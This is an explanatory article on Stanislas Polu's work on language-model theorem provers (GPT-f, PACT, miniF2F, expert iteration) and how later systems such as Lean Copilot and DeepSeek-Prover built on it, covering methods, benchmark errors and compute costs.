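# Stanislas Polu's work on AI theorem proving and its influence on later systems

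## GPT-f and PACT: language models that propose proof steps

Stanislas Polu is a software engineer who worked at OpenAI from 2019 to 2022 on language models that prove mathematical theorems in a form a computer can check. He joined from the payments company Stripe with no doctorate or research experience. In a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Agents @ Work*, he recalled that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, coached him while advising the company's reasoning team. He left to co-found Dust, which sells a platform for AI agents, and is now its chief technology officer, according to MLOps Community's *Agents & the $40M Bet on Multiplayer AI* (2026).

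*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) presented GPT-f, a language model coupled to a proof checker. *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (Jesse Michael Han, Rute, Yuhuai Wu, Edward Ayers and Polu, 2021) applied the approach to a different proof system and added a training method, PACT. Polu then worked with Kunhao Zheng and Han to build miniF2F, a set of competition problems for testing provers. In 2022, he and Han, Zheng, Mantas Baksys, Igor Babuschkin and Sutskever developed a learning loop called expert iteration.

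### Goals, tactics and the missing term

A proof assistant is software in which the user writes every step of a proof in a formal language and a small trusted program checks each one. A goal is a statement that still needs a proof. A tactic is one proof step, written as text, that proves a goal or replaces it with new ones. The user usually works backwards from the theorem, applying tactics to reduce it to simpler goals until none remain.

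Because the checker catches every error, a program can try steps at random without "proving" something false. But there are far too many steps to try, and for some steps the list of candidates is infinite. This is easy to see in Metamath, the proof assistant for which Polu and Sutskever built GPT-f, because Metamath has only one kind of step. The user picks a theorem already in the library and states what to substitute for each of its variables. If the theorem's conclusion then matches the goal, its hypotheses become the new goals.

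Suppose the goal is 3 + 2 = 5, and the library defines 4 as 3 + 1 and 5 as 4 + 1. A natural theorem to apply is transitivity (if A = B and B = C, then A = C). A simple algorithm can match the conclusion to the goal and find that A is 3 + 2 and C is 5. But B does not appear in the conclusion, so the goal does not determine it, and any expression is a legal choice. Choosing 17 − 12 would produce two true statements, both harder to prove than the original. The useful choice is 4 + 1, which leaves the goals 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5. The first takes a few more steps of the same kind to prove, and the second is the definition of 5.

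Mechanical matching cannot supply the required 4 + 1. Polu and Sutskever considered the inability to invent such terms a major weakness of automated provers compared with humans. They proposed that a language model might make up for this weakness because it produces text freely.

### How GPT-f works

GPT-f is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, and its main version has about 700 million parameters. Its training data came from set.mm, Metamath's main library, which held some 38,000 proofs made up of about 3 million steps. Polu and Sutskever turned each step into a line of text in which the keyword GOAL introduces the statement to prove and the keyword PROOFSTEP introduces the step that the human author took. In simplified notation, the example above becomes:

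```
GOAL ( 3 + 2 ) = 5
PROOFSTEP from A = B and B = C infer A = C
          A : ( 3 + 2 )    B : ( 4 + 1 )    C : 5
```

During a proof attempt, the model receives the text up to PROOFSTEP and writes the rest. It chooses a theorem and fills in its variables in one pass, whereas earlier provers for Metamath used separate networks for these two jobs. The model writes out the theorem's full statement instead of its name, and the program looks that statement up in the library. Polu reported that using full statements helped learning a good deal, presumably because theorem statements and substituted terms are the same sort of text.

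A single suggestion is often wrong, so GPT-f searches through many. The search begins with the theorem as its only open goal. The program samples 32 tactics from the model for that goal, drops duplicates and passes the rest to the checker. The checker rejects a tactic if its terms break Metamath's grammar, if the theorem it applies doesn't appear in the library before the one being proved, or if that theorem's conclusion, after substitution, doesn't match the goal. The program adds valid tactics to a tree and the goals they create to a queue. It then takes the next goal from the queue and repeats the procedure, up to 128 times per search in most of the experiments.

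The order of the queue matters a great deal because the budget is so small. In the basic version, the program ranks each goal by multiplying the probabilities the model gave the tactics leading to it. A goal reached by two tactics with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4 scores 0.2, so it comes after a goal reached by one tactic with probability 0.3. Each further step multiplies the score by another number below one, so this rule favours shallow goals, and the search sometimes spreads out when it should go deeper.

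Polu and Sutskever therefore trained a value function, a learned estimate of how promising a goal is. They needed no new network for it. They gave the same model a further kind of training text, consisting of a goal, the keyword OUTCOME and a single letter: P if an earlier search had proved the goal, N if it had not. The probability that the model assigns to P then serves as an estimate, f(g), that goal g is provable. A tactic is useful only if the search can close every goal it creates. The value of a goal is accordingly the product of the estimates for all the sibling goals g₁ to gₖ that came from the same tactic, the goal itself included:

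V(g) = f(g₁) × f(g₂) × … × f(gₖ)

If a tactic creates two goals with estimates of 0.9 and 0.5, both receive the value 0.45, the product of the two. The easier goal gets no priority, because proving it would be wasted effort if the other turned out to be impossible. The label N means only that the search ran out of budget, so it doesn't distinguish a true but difficult goal from an impossible one.

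The labels come from GPT-f's own searches. The program attempted every theorem in the training set and collected the proofs it found and the goals it visited. Polu and Sutskever then retrained the model on all of this data. They ran this cycle twice, in an early form of the expert iteration that Polu later studied in its own right.

### Results on Metamath

In the final test, GPT-f proved 56.22% of about 1,000 library theorems whose proofs had been held out of the training data. The previous best system, MetaGen-IL by Mingzhe Wang and Jia Deng, had reached 21.16%. Polu and Sutskever considered the two test procedures similar enough to compare the results directly. However, MetaGen-IL was much smaller, with three recurrent networks and roughly 300,000 parameters, and it used less computing power in both training and testing.

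A breakdown on a separate validation set of about 1,000 theorems gives a better idea of where the improvement came from.

| System | Theorems proved | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGen-IL | 21.16% | |
| GPT-f, 160 million parameters | 28.96% | One Transformer writes the whole step as text |
| GPT-f, 700 million parameters | 31.58% | Larger model |
| With mathematical pre-training | 42.56% | Training on web and mathematical text beforehand |
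| After two rounds of value-function training | 47.21% | Learned ordering of goals, more proofs to learn from |
| With 32 attempts per theorem instead of 4 | 56.50% | More search |

Pre-training helped most, and most of the gain came from ordinary web pages, which alone raised the 700-million-parameter model's score from 31.58% to 39.61%. The remaining three points came from WebMath, a mixture of program code, mathematics papers, and questions and answers from Math StackExchange. It is unclear exactly what the model learns from such text. Polu and Sutskever supposed that it learns features useful for formal reasoning, but granted that many of these may be shallow and syntactic.

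The value function added about four percentage points. When Polu and Sutskever retrained the model on newly found proofs but left out the value function, the model reached 43.15% after two rounds, compared with 47.21% when they included the function.

GPT-f's final setting allowed 256 goals per search, up from 128 in the earlier experiments. That change alone raised the success rate at four attempts only from 47.21% to 47.29%. Repeating the search from scratch helped much more. With the larger budget, GPT-f proved 42.90% of the theorems in two attempts and 56.50% in 32, and the last doubling, from 16 to 32, still added about two and a half points. Later papers would call the final figure pass@32, the share of problems solved in 32 attempts, but each attempt here is an entire search, so a single theorem can use as many as 262,000 sampled tactics.

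Whether the model invents terms is harder to measure, and Polu and Sutskever gave examples instead of a rate. One task was to prove that if n and (n + 1)/2 are both natural numbers, then n = 2m + 1 for some natural number m. The model supplied (n − 1)/2 for m, an expression that does not occur in the goal and the kind of term they had hoped for. In another proof, the decisive term matched a library theorem word for word, which they attributed to memorization, an ability that is still useful to a prover but weaker than invention.

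Metamath's users value short proofs, so Polu and Sutskever ran GPT-f on theorems already in the library to look for shorter proofs. They contributed 23, and the library's maintainers accepted them. After checking several rival systems and interviewing six experts, Polu and Sutskever believed this was the first time a deep learning system had contributed proofs that a formal mathematics community adopted. One Metamath user was impressed that GPT-f had found much shorter proofs even though the community had recently gone through the whole library shortening them.

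### The dispute over cost

Polu announced the work in September 2020 on the chat forum for users of Lean, another proof assistant, in a thread titled *GPT-f paper* (2020). Jason Rute, soon to be one of his co-authors on PACT, posted a long and mostly admiring summary there. His main complaint was the price of running the larger model once over the training theorems, which took 20,000 hours on V100 graphics processors, or about $20,000 by his estimate. He doubted that anyone without the support of a large research laboratory could build a comparable system. He noted that HOList, Google's prover for the proof assistant HOL Light, had gone through thousands of rounds of learning, compared with two for GPT-f, and that HOList's finished model could run on his laptop.

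Christian Szegedy, who worked on HOList, took the point further. His group had tried a similar idea at the start of 2020, using a Transformer to write out whole tactics, and had found the results "somewhat comparable" to those of its existing system but with far more computation. The existing system proved 70% of theorems on its own benchmark and needed only a few minutes per attempt on ordinary processors. Szegedy thought generative models would be more useful for proposing conjectures and filling in missing assumptions.

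Polu accepted the figure of 20,000 hours but explained that they were used to run proof searches over the training set, which produced the data for the value function. Training the model itself took only 500 to 1,000 hours. He added that systems like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had also used most of their computing power to generate data.

This is a fair clarification, but it does little to answer Rute. The value function learns from the searches, and each round took 20,000 hours, according to Polu and Sutskever's own paper. Even testing the 700-million-parameter model on the validation set took about 1,000 hours, or roughly one per theorem. Szegedy's comparison is harder to judge. The 70% and the 56% refer to different libraries in different formal systems, and although he guessed that HOL Light's theorems were a little harder, nobody had run the two provers on the same problems. Rute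 himself saw GPT-f's generality as its great attraction, since a model that reads and writes plain text needs no redesign for a new formal language.

### PACT: more training data from the same proofs

Metamath had made the experiments quick, but writing proofs in it is laborious. Adding two nine-digit numbers takes 48 steps on average, where most other proof assistants need a single tactic, a short command that can start a procedure to find and fill in many small steps. Lean has such tactics, which are a large part of why mathematicians were using it. Its community library, mathlib, contained more than 46,000 lemmas by the time Han and colleagues wrote their paper.

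The same convenience also means there is less training data. set.mm yields about 3 million proof steps, but Han and colleagues could extract only about 128,000 human-written tactics from Lean. A large model soon memorises a collection of that size and stops improving on new theorems. GPT-f may have had a similar problem. Its version with 1.5 billion parameters did no better than the one with 700 million, and Polu and Sutskever named the limited training set as a possible reason.

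PACT (proof artifact co-training) gets around the shortage by using the proof terms that Lean already stores. A proof term is a complete low-level record of the argument. Each tactic builds a piece of it when it runs, and Lean's trusted core checks the result. The proof term contains all the detail that the tactics spared the human author from writing.

Take a small theorem about integers from mathlib: if a ≠ b, then a − b ≠ 0. The human proof uses three tactics. The opening one assumes, for contradiction, that a − b = 0. The next invokes the hypothesis a ≠ b, so that it now suffices to prove a = b. The last applies a library lemma, int.eq_of_sub_eq_zero, by which two integers with zero difference are equal. Lean stores the result as a nested expression, and its innermost part reads, in essence,

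```
h (int.eq_of_sub_eq_zero hab)
```

where h stands for the hypothesis a ≠ b and hab for the assumption a − b = 0. Now delete the part in brackets. Lean can work out what belongs in the gap, namely a proof of a = b, and which facts are available there. One gap thus gives several exercises for the model. Given the facts and the goal a = b, it can practise predicting the next lemma, int.eq_of_sub_eq_zero, or the entire missing expression. Given the expression with its gap, it can practise predicting what kind of statement the gap must prove.

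A program can cut such a gap at every point of every proof term, so it quickly produces many examples. Han and colleagues defined nine tasks in all, including deciding whether a given lemma is used in the missing piece, writing out in full what Lean normally abbreviates, and guessing a theorem's name from its statement. Together the tasks supply about 21 million examples, more than 160 times the number of human tactics. Han and colleagues noted that predicting the next lemma is the task on which Polu and Sutskever had trained GPT-f for Metamath.

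Han and colleagues shuffled all the examples together with the human tactics and marked each task with its own keyword. When the model proves theorems, it receives only the keyword for tactics, so the other tasks can help only through what the model learned from them in training.

### Did the extra tasks cause the gain?

The test set had 3,071 theorems, again with their proofs kept out of training. Lean's built-in search tactic, tidy, proved 9.9% of them. An 837-million-parameter model pre-trained on WebMath and then trained only on human tactics proved 32.2%. Adding all nine extra tasks to the training mix raised this to 48.4%.

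That pair of runs is the central evidence, because architecture, pre-training and search were identical and only the training mixture differed. However, more varied data also slows memorisation, which could have produced the gain whatever the extra data contained. The tactics-only model had its best validation score after 1 billion tokens (word fragments) of training, whereas the co-trained model kept improving until 71 billion. Han and colleagues therefore trained another tactics-only model with dropout, a standard technique that discourages memorisation by randomly switching off parts of the network. It reached 33.6%, a gain of 1.4 points, compared with 16 from co-training. Dropout is only one such technique, but the size of the difference makes it very likely that the content of the extra tasks matters.

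It is less certain which tasks matter most, because Han and colleagues lacked the computing power to test all nine separately and instead split them into two groups. Adding only the two tasks closest to writing a tactic, predicting the next lemma and predicting the whole proof term, gave 40.0%. Adding only the other seven gave 46.0%, which is surprising because some of them barely resemble proving. Training on the extra tasks and tactics together also worked better than training on the extra tasks first and then on tactics alone, which gave 44.0%.

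Two further checks tested how far the 48% can be trusted. The pre-training text came from the web, which contains copies of mathlib proofs, so the first check left out the 755 test theorems whose names appeared in that text or easily might have. The result fell to 47.4%. The second, harder check used 2,807 theorems added to mathlib in the five weeks after the data collection, many of them about concepts new to the model. It proved 37.1% of these. The drop is larger than it looks, because many of the new theorems were trivial, and tidy proved 21.8% of the new theorems, more than double its earlier rate. The model still beat built-in automation on new mathematics, but by much less than the main result suggests.

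Han and colleagues also released a version of the prover as a tactic that Lean users in a public beta could call. More than a third of the proofs their models found were shorter than the human originals. Nineteen changes to mathlib listed GPT-f as a co-author. For one lemma about computable functions, the maintainer of that part of the library called the model's trick "clever" and knew of no one who had used it there before.

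PACT extracts more training data from each existing proof but adds no new theorems. Han and colleagues acknowledged this limit and thought it applied equally to a prover that learns from its own successes. Either kind of system eventually runs out of things to learn from a fixed library, and would need new problems of the right difficulty to keep improving.

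## miniF2F and expert iteration: learning from problems without proofs

After PACT, Polu's group still needed new problems for its provers to learn from. It also needed a better test, because GPT-f's results on Metamath and Lean came from different theorems, and many library theorems exist only because of how a particular library defines things. In *MiniF2F*, Zheng, Han and Polu (2021) therefore collected 488 competition and textbook problems and stated them formally in several proof assistants. The Lean and Metamath versions came first, with partial versions for Isabelle and HOL Light.

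### How miniF2F works

The benchmark has a validation set for development and a test set, with 244 problems in each. Each set contains 20 problems labelled IMO (the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students). Another 60 come from the AMC and AIME, two American contests, and 130 come from MATH, a collection of school competition problems graded by difficulty. The other 34 are exercises in algebra, number theory and induction. Geometry and combinatorics are scarce because most proof assistants had little support for stating such problems.

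Each problem needs a statement, but a proof is optional. A trained person needed about 15 minutes to write a statement and half as long to review one.

Many contest problems require an answer rather than a proof, so Zheng and colleagues had to rephrase them. In one AMC problem, two non-zero real numbers satisfy ab = a − b, and contestants choose a possible value of a/b + b/a − ab from a list of five. In the formal version, the task is to prove that the expression equals 2. Zheng and colleagues treated "find all" problems the same way, and acknowledged that proving a given answer is sometimes much easier than finding it.

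The first scores on the test set were:

| Prover | Proof assistant | 1 attempt | 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-f | Metamath | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Search through a fixed list of tactics | Lean | 18.0% | |
| GPT-f with PACT | Lean | 24.6% | 29.2% |

The two versions of GPT-f had the same size and search budget, and their training used similar amounts of computing power, so Zheng and colleagues attributed the gap between them mainly to Lean's tactics. For example, one problem was to prove that ab ≤ 1 if a² + b² = 2. Lean's tactic for nonlinear inequalities, nlinarith, cannot prove this on its own, but GPT-f called it with a few extra facts, including (a − b)² ≥ 0. Expanding that square gives 2ab ≤ a² + b² = 2, and therefore ab ≤ 1. The model had again supplied a term that does not appear in the goal, this time as a hint to a tactic.

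Much of the 24.6% is also due to the tactics. A fixed list of 17 tactics, with no learning, reached 18.0%, and GPT-f solved about 16 more problems with a single attempt at each.

Zheng and colleagues also compared GPT-f with GPT-3, a larger model. GPT-f proved 51.4% of the algebra problems they had taken from MATH, while GPT-3 had answered 6.0% of MATH's algebra problems in ordinary language. The comparison gave GPT-f an advantage, because the formal statements already contain the answers, which GPT-3 had to find.

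### Errors in the statements

A proof assistant cannot check that a formal statement matches the contest problem. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, gave an example from among the problems that their own prover had solved, imo_1961_p1. The Olympiad problem gives three equations,

x + y + z = a,  x² + y² + z² = b²,  xy = z²

and asks contestants to solve them and to find the conditions on a and b that make x, y and z distinct positive numbers. The miniF2F version supplies the conditions, a > 0 and b² < a² < 3b². It asks only for a proof that they hold whenever x, y and z are distinct and positive. The prover doesn't have to solve the equations, or to show that the conditions are sufficient.

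Such weaknesses drew wider attention in November 2022, after Meta announced that its prover had solved ten IMO problems. In the Lean forum thread *Meta IMO result* (2022), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard described a problem where the task is to find the smallest N with a certain property. The formal version required only a proof that N is at least 19, so the prover ruled out 1 to 18 and never had to show that 19 works. Joseph Myers, a mathlib contributor, pointed out that imo_2007_p6 was problem A6 on the shortlist of candidates for the 2007 Olympiad, not problem 6 of the Olympiad itself.

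Albert Jiang, who had helped correct the benchmark, replied that there had been about 40 fixes and recommended a newer copy that Meta maintained. But earlier papers had all used the original version, so adopting the corrections would make new scores impossible to compare with old ones. Zheng welcomed help from the community because Polu and Han had moved on to other work.

Later audits found far more errors. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, checked all 488 problems by hand and changed more than 300 Lean statements. They reported an error in about 40% of the formal statements, most often one that made the problem easier.

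Sixteen statements, 13 of them in the test set, were impossible to prove. In one, the cube root of a real number r and the reciprocal of that root add up to 3, and the goal is to prove that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. Lean's general power function returns a positive value for the cube root of a negative number, instead of the usual negative one, so some negative r satisfies the assumption but not the conclusion.

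Ospanov and colleagues released two corrected versions. One still includes the answers, while the other makes the prover find or choose the answer, as in the contest. They ran five provers from 2024 and 2025 on both. Compared with the original test set, scores fell by 5 to 10 points on the version with answers and by 8 to 12 points on the other. The 13 unprovable statements in the original had lowered scores, since no prover could legitimately solve more than 231 of the 244 problems. After the repairs, the five provers solved between four and eight of those 13. Overall, though, the errors had inflated scores. They did not test GPT-f, so the size of the effect on its results is unknown.

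The number of errors an audit finds depends on what it counts. *Discover and Prove* (2026) reports only about 15 mismatches in miniF2F, but treats the removal of given answers as a separate task. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checkers on seven variants of miniF2F. Depending on the variant, 0 to 13 findings had a machine-checked certificate that a statement is unprovable or has contradictory assumptions.

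Both of Ospanov and colleagues' corrected versions had eight such findings, including three counterexamples. This is hard to reconcile with their report that they had a formal proof of every statement, unless the two groups examined different copies. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also noted that papers often fail to name the variant they used, which makes it unreliable to compare scores across papers. Comparisons within one paper are safer, because every model is tested on statements with the same errors.

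### Practising without an opponent

A chess program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, but a prover has only the statements it is given. If they are all too hard, it finds no proofs and has nothing new to learn from. Polu and colleagues proposed giving the prover many statements of varied difficulty, without proofs. It would prove the easy ones and learn from those proofs, which might help it prove harder ones.

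The learning loop came from game playing. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration under that name for the board game Hex. A slow tree search, the "expert", finds strong moves. A neural network, the "apprentice", learns to predict them and then guides the next search, which finds even stronger moves. The program learned from scratch and won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when each used 10,000 search iterations per move.

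DeepMind developed the same idea independently for its Go program AlphaGo Zero, as Anthony and colleagues acknowledged. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) then extended the approach to chess and shogi with AlphaZero. Polu and colleagues credited the AlphaZero paper with introducing expert iteration, although Anthony and colleagues had published their own paper months earlier.

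The loop needs many proof searches. The PACT software ran each search inside Lean, which made the software hard to modify or run on many machines. Polu and colleagues replaced it with lean-gym, a small program with two commands. One takes a theorem's name and returns its opening goal, and the other takes a goal and a tactic and returns the resulting goal or an error. Any outside program can therefore control the search, and the group ran thousands of searches in parallel.

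The base model was a 774-million-parameter GPT-f that had already learned from human tactics and part of the PACT data. Each round of the loop had four steps:

1. **Search.** The current model attempts every statement, usually once. Each search can explore up to 512 goals, with eight sampled tactics for each.
2. **Keep the successes.** The steps of each verified proof become examples of good tactics. Every goal visited in a successful search, proved or not, becomes an example for the value function. The program discards failed searches.
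3. **Merge and remove duplicates.** The program pools the new examples with those from earlier rounds. If it has proved the same goal several times, it records only the length of the shortest proof. Polu and colleagues found that removing duplicates was important for keeping the loop stable.
4. **Retrain.** Training starts again from the base model, not from the latest one, and goes once through the pooled examples and the human tactics.

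The value function also changed. The original GPT-f estimated only whether a goal was provable, whereas the new version estimates how long the proof will be. It sorts goals into 11 buckets. Bucket 0 is for goals that the search failed to prove, bucket 1 for proofs of more than 20 tactics, and buckets 2 to 10 for progressively shorter proofs. If p_b(g) is the probability that the model gives to bucket b for goal g, the value printed in the paper is

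v(g) = (1/11) × (0 × p₀(g) + 1 × p₁(g) + … + 10 × p₁₀(g))

Polu and colleagues wrote that a goal certain to be in bucket 10 has the value 1, but their formula divides by 11, which gives 10/11. The divisor should be 10. The error doesn't affect the search, because dividing every value by the same number leaves the goals in the same order.

Estimating length steers the search towards short proofs, but the benefit was small. With the new value function, the search proved 56.3% of held-out mathlib theorems in one attempt, compared with 55.6% with the old kind.

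### Three experiments

Polu and colleagues first ran expert iteration on about 25,000 mathlib theorems whose human proofs were already in the training data. Over eight rounds, the share of these theorems the model could prove still rose from 67.8% to 76.0%, and the average proof shrank from 4.8 tactics to 4.0. By the end, the model's own proofs and searches supplied more than 90% of its training data. On held-out theorems, pass@1 rose from 56.3% to 62.6%.

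Polu and his colleagues also ran the loop without retraining, to test whether more search alone would do as well. The total number of theorems proved grew more slowly, even after they adjusted for the computing power that retraining had used. They made this adjustment by extrapolating from the search-only results, not by doing a separate run, but the gap was wide.

The second experiment tested whether the loop could learn to solve problems that it couldn't solve at the start. A program generated 5,600 inequalities by combining well-known ones, such as the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, up to six levels deep. Polu and colleagues supplied proofs for only 100 separate, easy examples. The loop eventually proved just six of the 800 inequalities at the deepest level, but search without retraining proved none. This supports the idea that solving easier problems can lead to solving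 harder ones.

For the third experiment, the group wrote formal statements for 327 exercises, 302 from two problem-solving textbooks and 25 from MATH. They added these to the mathlib theorems and the inequalities, and ran the loop on the whole collection. It solved 100 of the 327. The results on the miniF2F test set were:

| Model | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 25.9% | 31.1% | 33.6% |
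| After the loop on mathlib | 27.2% | 33.0% | 35.2% |
| After the loop on the whole collection | 29.6% | 34.5% | 36.6% |

### How much the loop helped

The 36.6% result is not directly comparable with the previous best of 29.2%, because it used 64 attempts per problem and the earlier one used eight. At 64 attempts, the loop added three points, or about seven problems out of 244, and the extra statements accounted for roughly half of that. The gain on the validation set was larger, from 41.2% to 47.3%, but Polu and colleagues tracked their progress on that set from round to round, so the test set is a more reliable measure.

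The full loop took about 2,000 A100-days, equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 graphics processor for more than five years. A single search took about 0.1 A100-hours, so the same computing time would have allowed nearly 2,000 attempts at every test problem with the original model. That model had gained 2.5 points when its attempts rose from eight to 64, so another thirtyfold increase might have closed much of the gap. Polu and colleagues adjusted for computing power this way only on mathlib, so it is unclear whether the loop was the better use of computing time for miniF2F. However, the loop also produces an improved model that can be reused on new problems.

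The model from the third experiment was the only one to solve two problems adapted from the IMO and two from the AIME. Some of these were easier than the originals. The IMO problem imo_1961_p1 was weakened, and the AIME problem aime_1990_p4 came with three helpful assumptions that Ospanov and colleagues later removed because the contest had not provided them.

The other IMO problem, from 1964, is a faithfully formalized inequality about the sides of a triangle, but its proof is a single call to nlinarith with a few squares as hints. In the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI Solves (Some) Formal Math Olympiad Problems*, one commenter objected that most of the proof came from Lean's tactics. Another replied that a short line can still be hard to find, because very few of the possible lines of that length would work.

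Both are partly right, but these hints are weak evidence of invention because they are squares of differences between the variables, which a simple program could list. A better example is an AMC problem where the prover has to show that ((n + 2)! − (n + 1)!)/n! is always a perfect square. The formal statement doesn't specify which number to square. The model generated n + 1, which is correct, and completed the proof in two more steps.

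### The limits, and a proposal

Polu and colleagues thought the main limitation was that their models could rarely chain more than two or three non-trivial steps of reasoning. The models sometimes stated an intermediate claim and proved it first, as mathematicians do with lemmas, but these claims were usually shallow. The group suggested designing search methods that make better use of such claims.

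Polu and colleagues also wanted more statements. The loop had left 227 of the 327 exercises unsolved, which they took as a sign that the collection had too few problems of intermediate difficulty. Writing a statement takes much less work than writing a proof, but at 15 minutes each, a million statements would still take 250,000 hours. They therefore proposed to produce statements automatically, either with more generators like the one for inequalities or by machine translation of ordinary mathematical text, known as autoformalization. They thought that continuous self-improvement in formal mathematics might reduce to the problem of producing statements, but they did not test translation.

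Accurate translation is difficult. When Ospanov and colleagues tried two translation models on the original miniF2F test problems, an automatic judge approved about 98% of the translations from each, but Lean experts accepted 63% from one model and 91% from the other. Such errors are serious in a benchmark but may be tolerable in training, as Myers had suggested in the 2022 forum thread. A mistranslated statement that has a proof is still a valid exercise, and one without a proof only wastes search time.

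## What Lean Copilot, DeepSeek-Prover and AlphaProof took from this work

Polu and colleagues never tested their 2022 proposal to translate ordinary mathematics into formal statements, and other groups built the next provers. Lean Copilot, from Caltech, helps people write proofs in Lean. DeepSeek-Prover is a family of open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and AlphaProof is Google DeepMind's system for olympiad problems. The papers on all three cite GPT-f, but a citation alone is weak evidence of influence. Reused data, software or training methods are better evidence. A resemblance between two systems can mislead, because both may have borrowed from something older.

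### Lean Copilot

GPT-f influenced Lean Copilot mainly through LeanDojo, an open-source toolkit. In *LeanDojo*, Yang, Swope and colleagues (2023) complained that none of the existing provers based on language models was open, so outsiders could not rerun them. Their toolkit extracts training data from Lean and lets a program control Lean with the same two operations as lean-gym, the program used in Polu's expert iteration.

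Yang and colleagues also found that lean-gym rejected 21.1% of correct human proofs because of how it set up Lean's environment. LeanDojo reduced this to 1.4%. Such errors could have lowered OpenAI's 2022 scores and kept some valid proofs out of the training loop. The size of the effect is unknown because Yang and colleagues measured the errors on human proofs and could not rerun the OpenAI models.

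ReProver, the prover that came with the toolkit, writes candidate tactics as text and explores them with best-first search, always expanding the most promising goal. For this search, Yang and colleagues cite the PACT, miniF2F and expert iteration papers, among others. They added retrieval. GPT-f had to generate the names of library lemmas from what it had learned in training, whereas ReProver looks them up. One network turns the goal and every available lemma into vectors, and the program then gives the tactic-writing network the 100 lemmas whose vectors are most similar to the goal's. Retrieval raised the share of held-out mathlib theorems proved from 47.6% to 51.2%. On a harder test, where every proof needed a lemma that no training proof had used, the share rose from 23.2% to 26.3%.

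ReProver left out mathematical pre-training, PACT's extra tasks and expert iteration. It has 299 million parameters and was trained in five days on one GPU. With one attempt per problem, it still solved 26.5% of the miniF2F test set. OpenAI's model solved 25.9% before the learning loop and 29.6% after it. In 2020 Rute doubted that anyone outside a large laboratory could build a system comparable to GPT-f. Within three years, a mostly academic group had come close on this benchmark.

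Three members of the group then brought ReProver into the Lean editor. Song, Yang and Anandkumar (2024), in *Lean Copilot*, built three tools:

- `suggest_tactics` asks the model for possible next steps, runs each one in Lean and discards those that fail. The user sees which goals each remaining tactic would leave and clicks on one to insert it.
- `search_proof` looks for a complete proof. It extends Aesop, a Lean tactic that searches with a fixed set of rules, by adding the model's suggestions for each new goal.
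- `select_premises` lists library lemmas that may be useful.

Song and colleagues tested the tools on 168 theorems from an introductory textbook, *Mathematics in Lean*. They simulated a user by entering the book's proof one tactic at a time and checking after each one whether the tool could finish the proof. The simulated user had to enter 2.08 tactics on average with `search_proof`, compared with 3.86 with Aesop alone. `search_proof` proved 63.7% of the theorems with no help.

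The paper's main result is that `search_proof` automates 74.2% of proof steps, an average of each theorem's percentage. The book's proofs average 5.85 tactics, and the tool automates about 64% of all their steps combined. The evaluation had no human participants, so it did not measure how much time the tool would save a working mathematician.

The Lean tactic lean-gptf, by Ayers, Alex Best, Han and Polu, had already called a language model from inside Lean. Song and colleagues cite it, and describe LeanDojo's combination of tactic generation and search as "GPT-f" in style. They added a way to run the model within Lean, even on an ordinary laptop, whereas earlier tools had sent requests to a separate Python program. *LeanDojo-v2* (2026) continues this line of open tools.

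### DeepSeek-Prover

Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover*, did at scale what Polu and colleagues had proposed. They collected 869,659 problems from the web and used a model with 7 billion parameters to translate them into Lean. They then used the model to grade the translations and dropped those that were too simple or otherwise poor. They also discarded statements with contradictory assumptions, which they detected by using the model to search for a proof of a falsehood from them. For example, one translation assumed that z² = −1 for every complex number z, which would allow anything to be proved.

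These filters left 712,073 statements, at least a fifth of which were still wrong. The model therefore tried to prove each statement and its negation in parallel, and stopped when either attempt succeeded. Both kinds of proof became training data. Xin and colleagues repeated the whole cycle, including the translation, until it stopped helping, and ended with 8 million statements and proofs.

Over five versions of the model, the score on the miniF2F test set rose from 34.0% to 46.3% with 128 attempts per problem. Polu's loop had gained only three to four points on this set, so the result supports the view that earlier provers had too few statements to train on. It is less clear whether the gain came from the variety of the statements or their quantity. Training on translated problems gave 42.6%, compared with 31.2% for mathlib alone, but the translated data was 13 times larger.

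DeepSeek-Prover replaced GPT-f's step-by-step search with whole-proof generation, in which the model writes a complete proof and Lean checks it at the end. This is simpler and takes less compute, but the model has to predict how each tactic will change the goals. Xin and colleagues trace the method to Baldur and other systems from 2022 and 2023.

The next version, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2024), brought back some of the search. The program cuts a failed proof at its first error, adds Lean's current goals as a comment and lets the model continue. A tree search chooses which partial proof to resume and favours those that lead to new goals. The software that extracts the goals comes partly from LeanDojo.

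This version also added reinforcement learning. The model generates 32 candidate proofs of a theorem, Lean checks each one, and training makes the successful ones more likely relative to the failures, whereas expert iteration trains the model only on successful proofs. With about 100,000 generated proofs per problem, reinforcement learning raised the score from 57.4% to 60.2%, and tree search raised it to 62.7%.

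Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, taught the prover to split a problem into smaller ones. DeepSeek-V3, a large general-purpose model, first plans a proof in ordinary language and then writes an outline in Lean. For the inequality from miniF2F discussed earlier, an outline might look like this:

```
theorem bound (a b : ℝ) (h : a^2 + b^2 = 2) : a * b ≤ 1 := by
  have h₁ : 0 ≤ (a - b)^2 := by sorry
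  have h₂ : 2 * (a * b) ≤ a^2 + b^2 := by sorry
  linarith
```

Each `have` states an intermediate claim, and `sorry` marks a missing proof. A smaller prover fills the gaps one by one and may use h₁ when it proves h₂. Every claim also becomes a training problem, with and without the earlier claims as assumptions. If the smaller prover fills every gap, the program joins the finished proof to DeepSeek-V3's plan. The final model learned from several hundred such examples to plan before writing the proof, and reinforcement learning improved it further.

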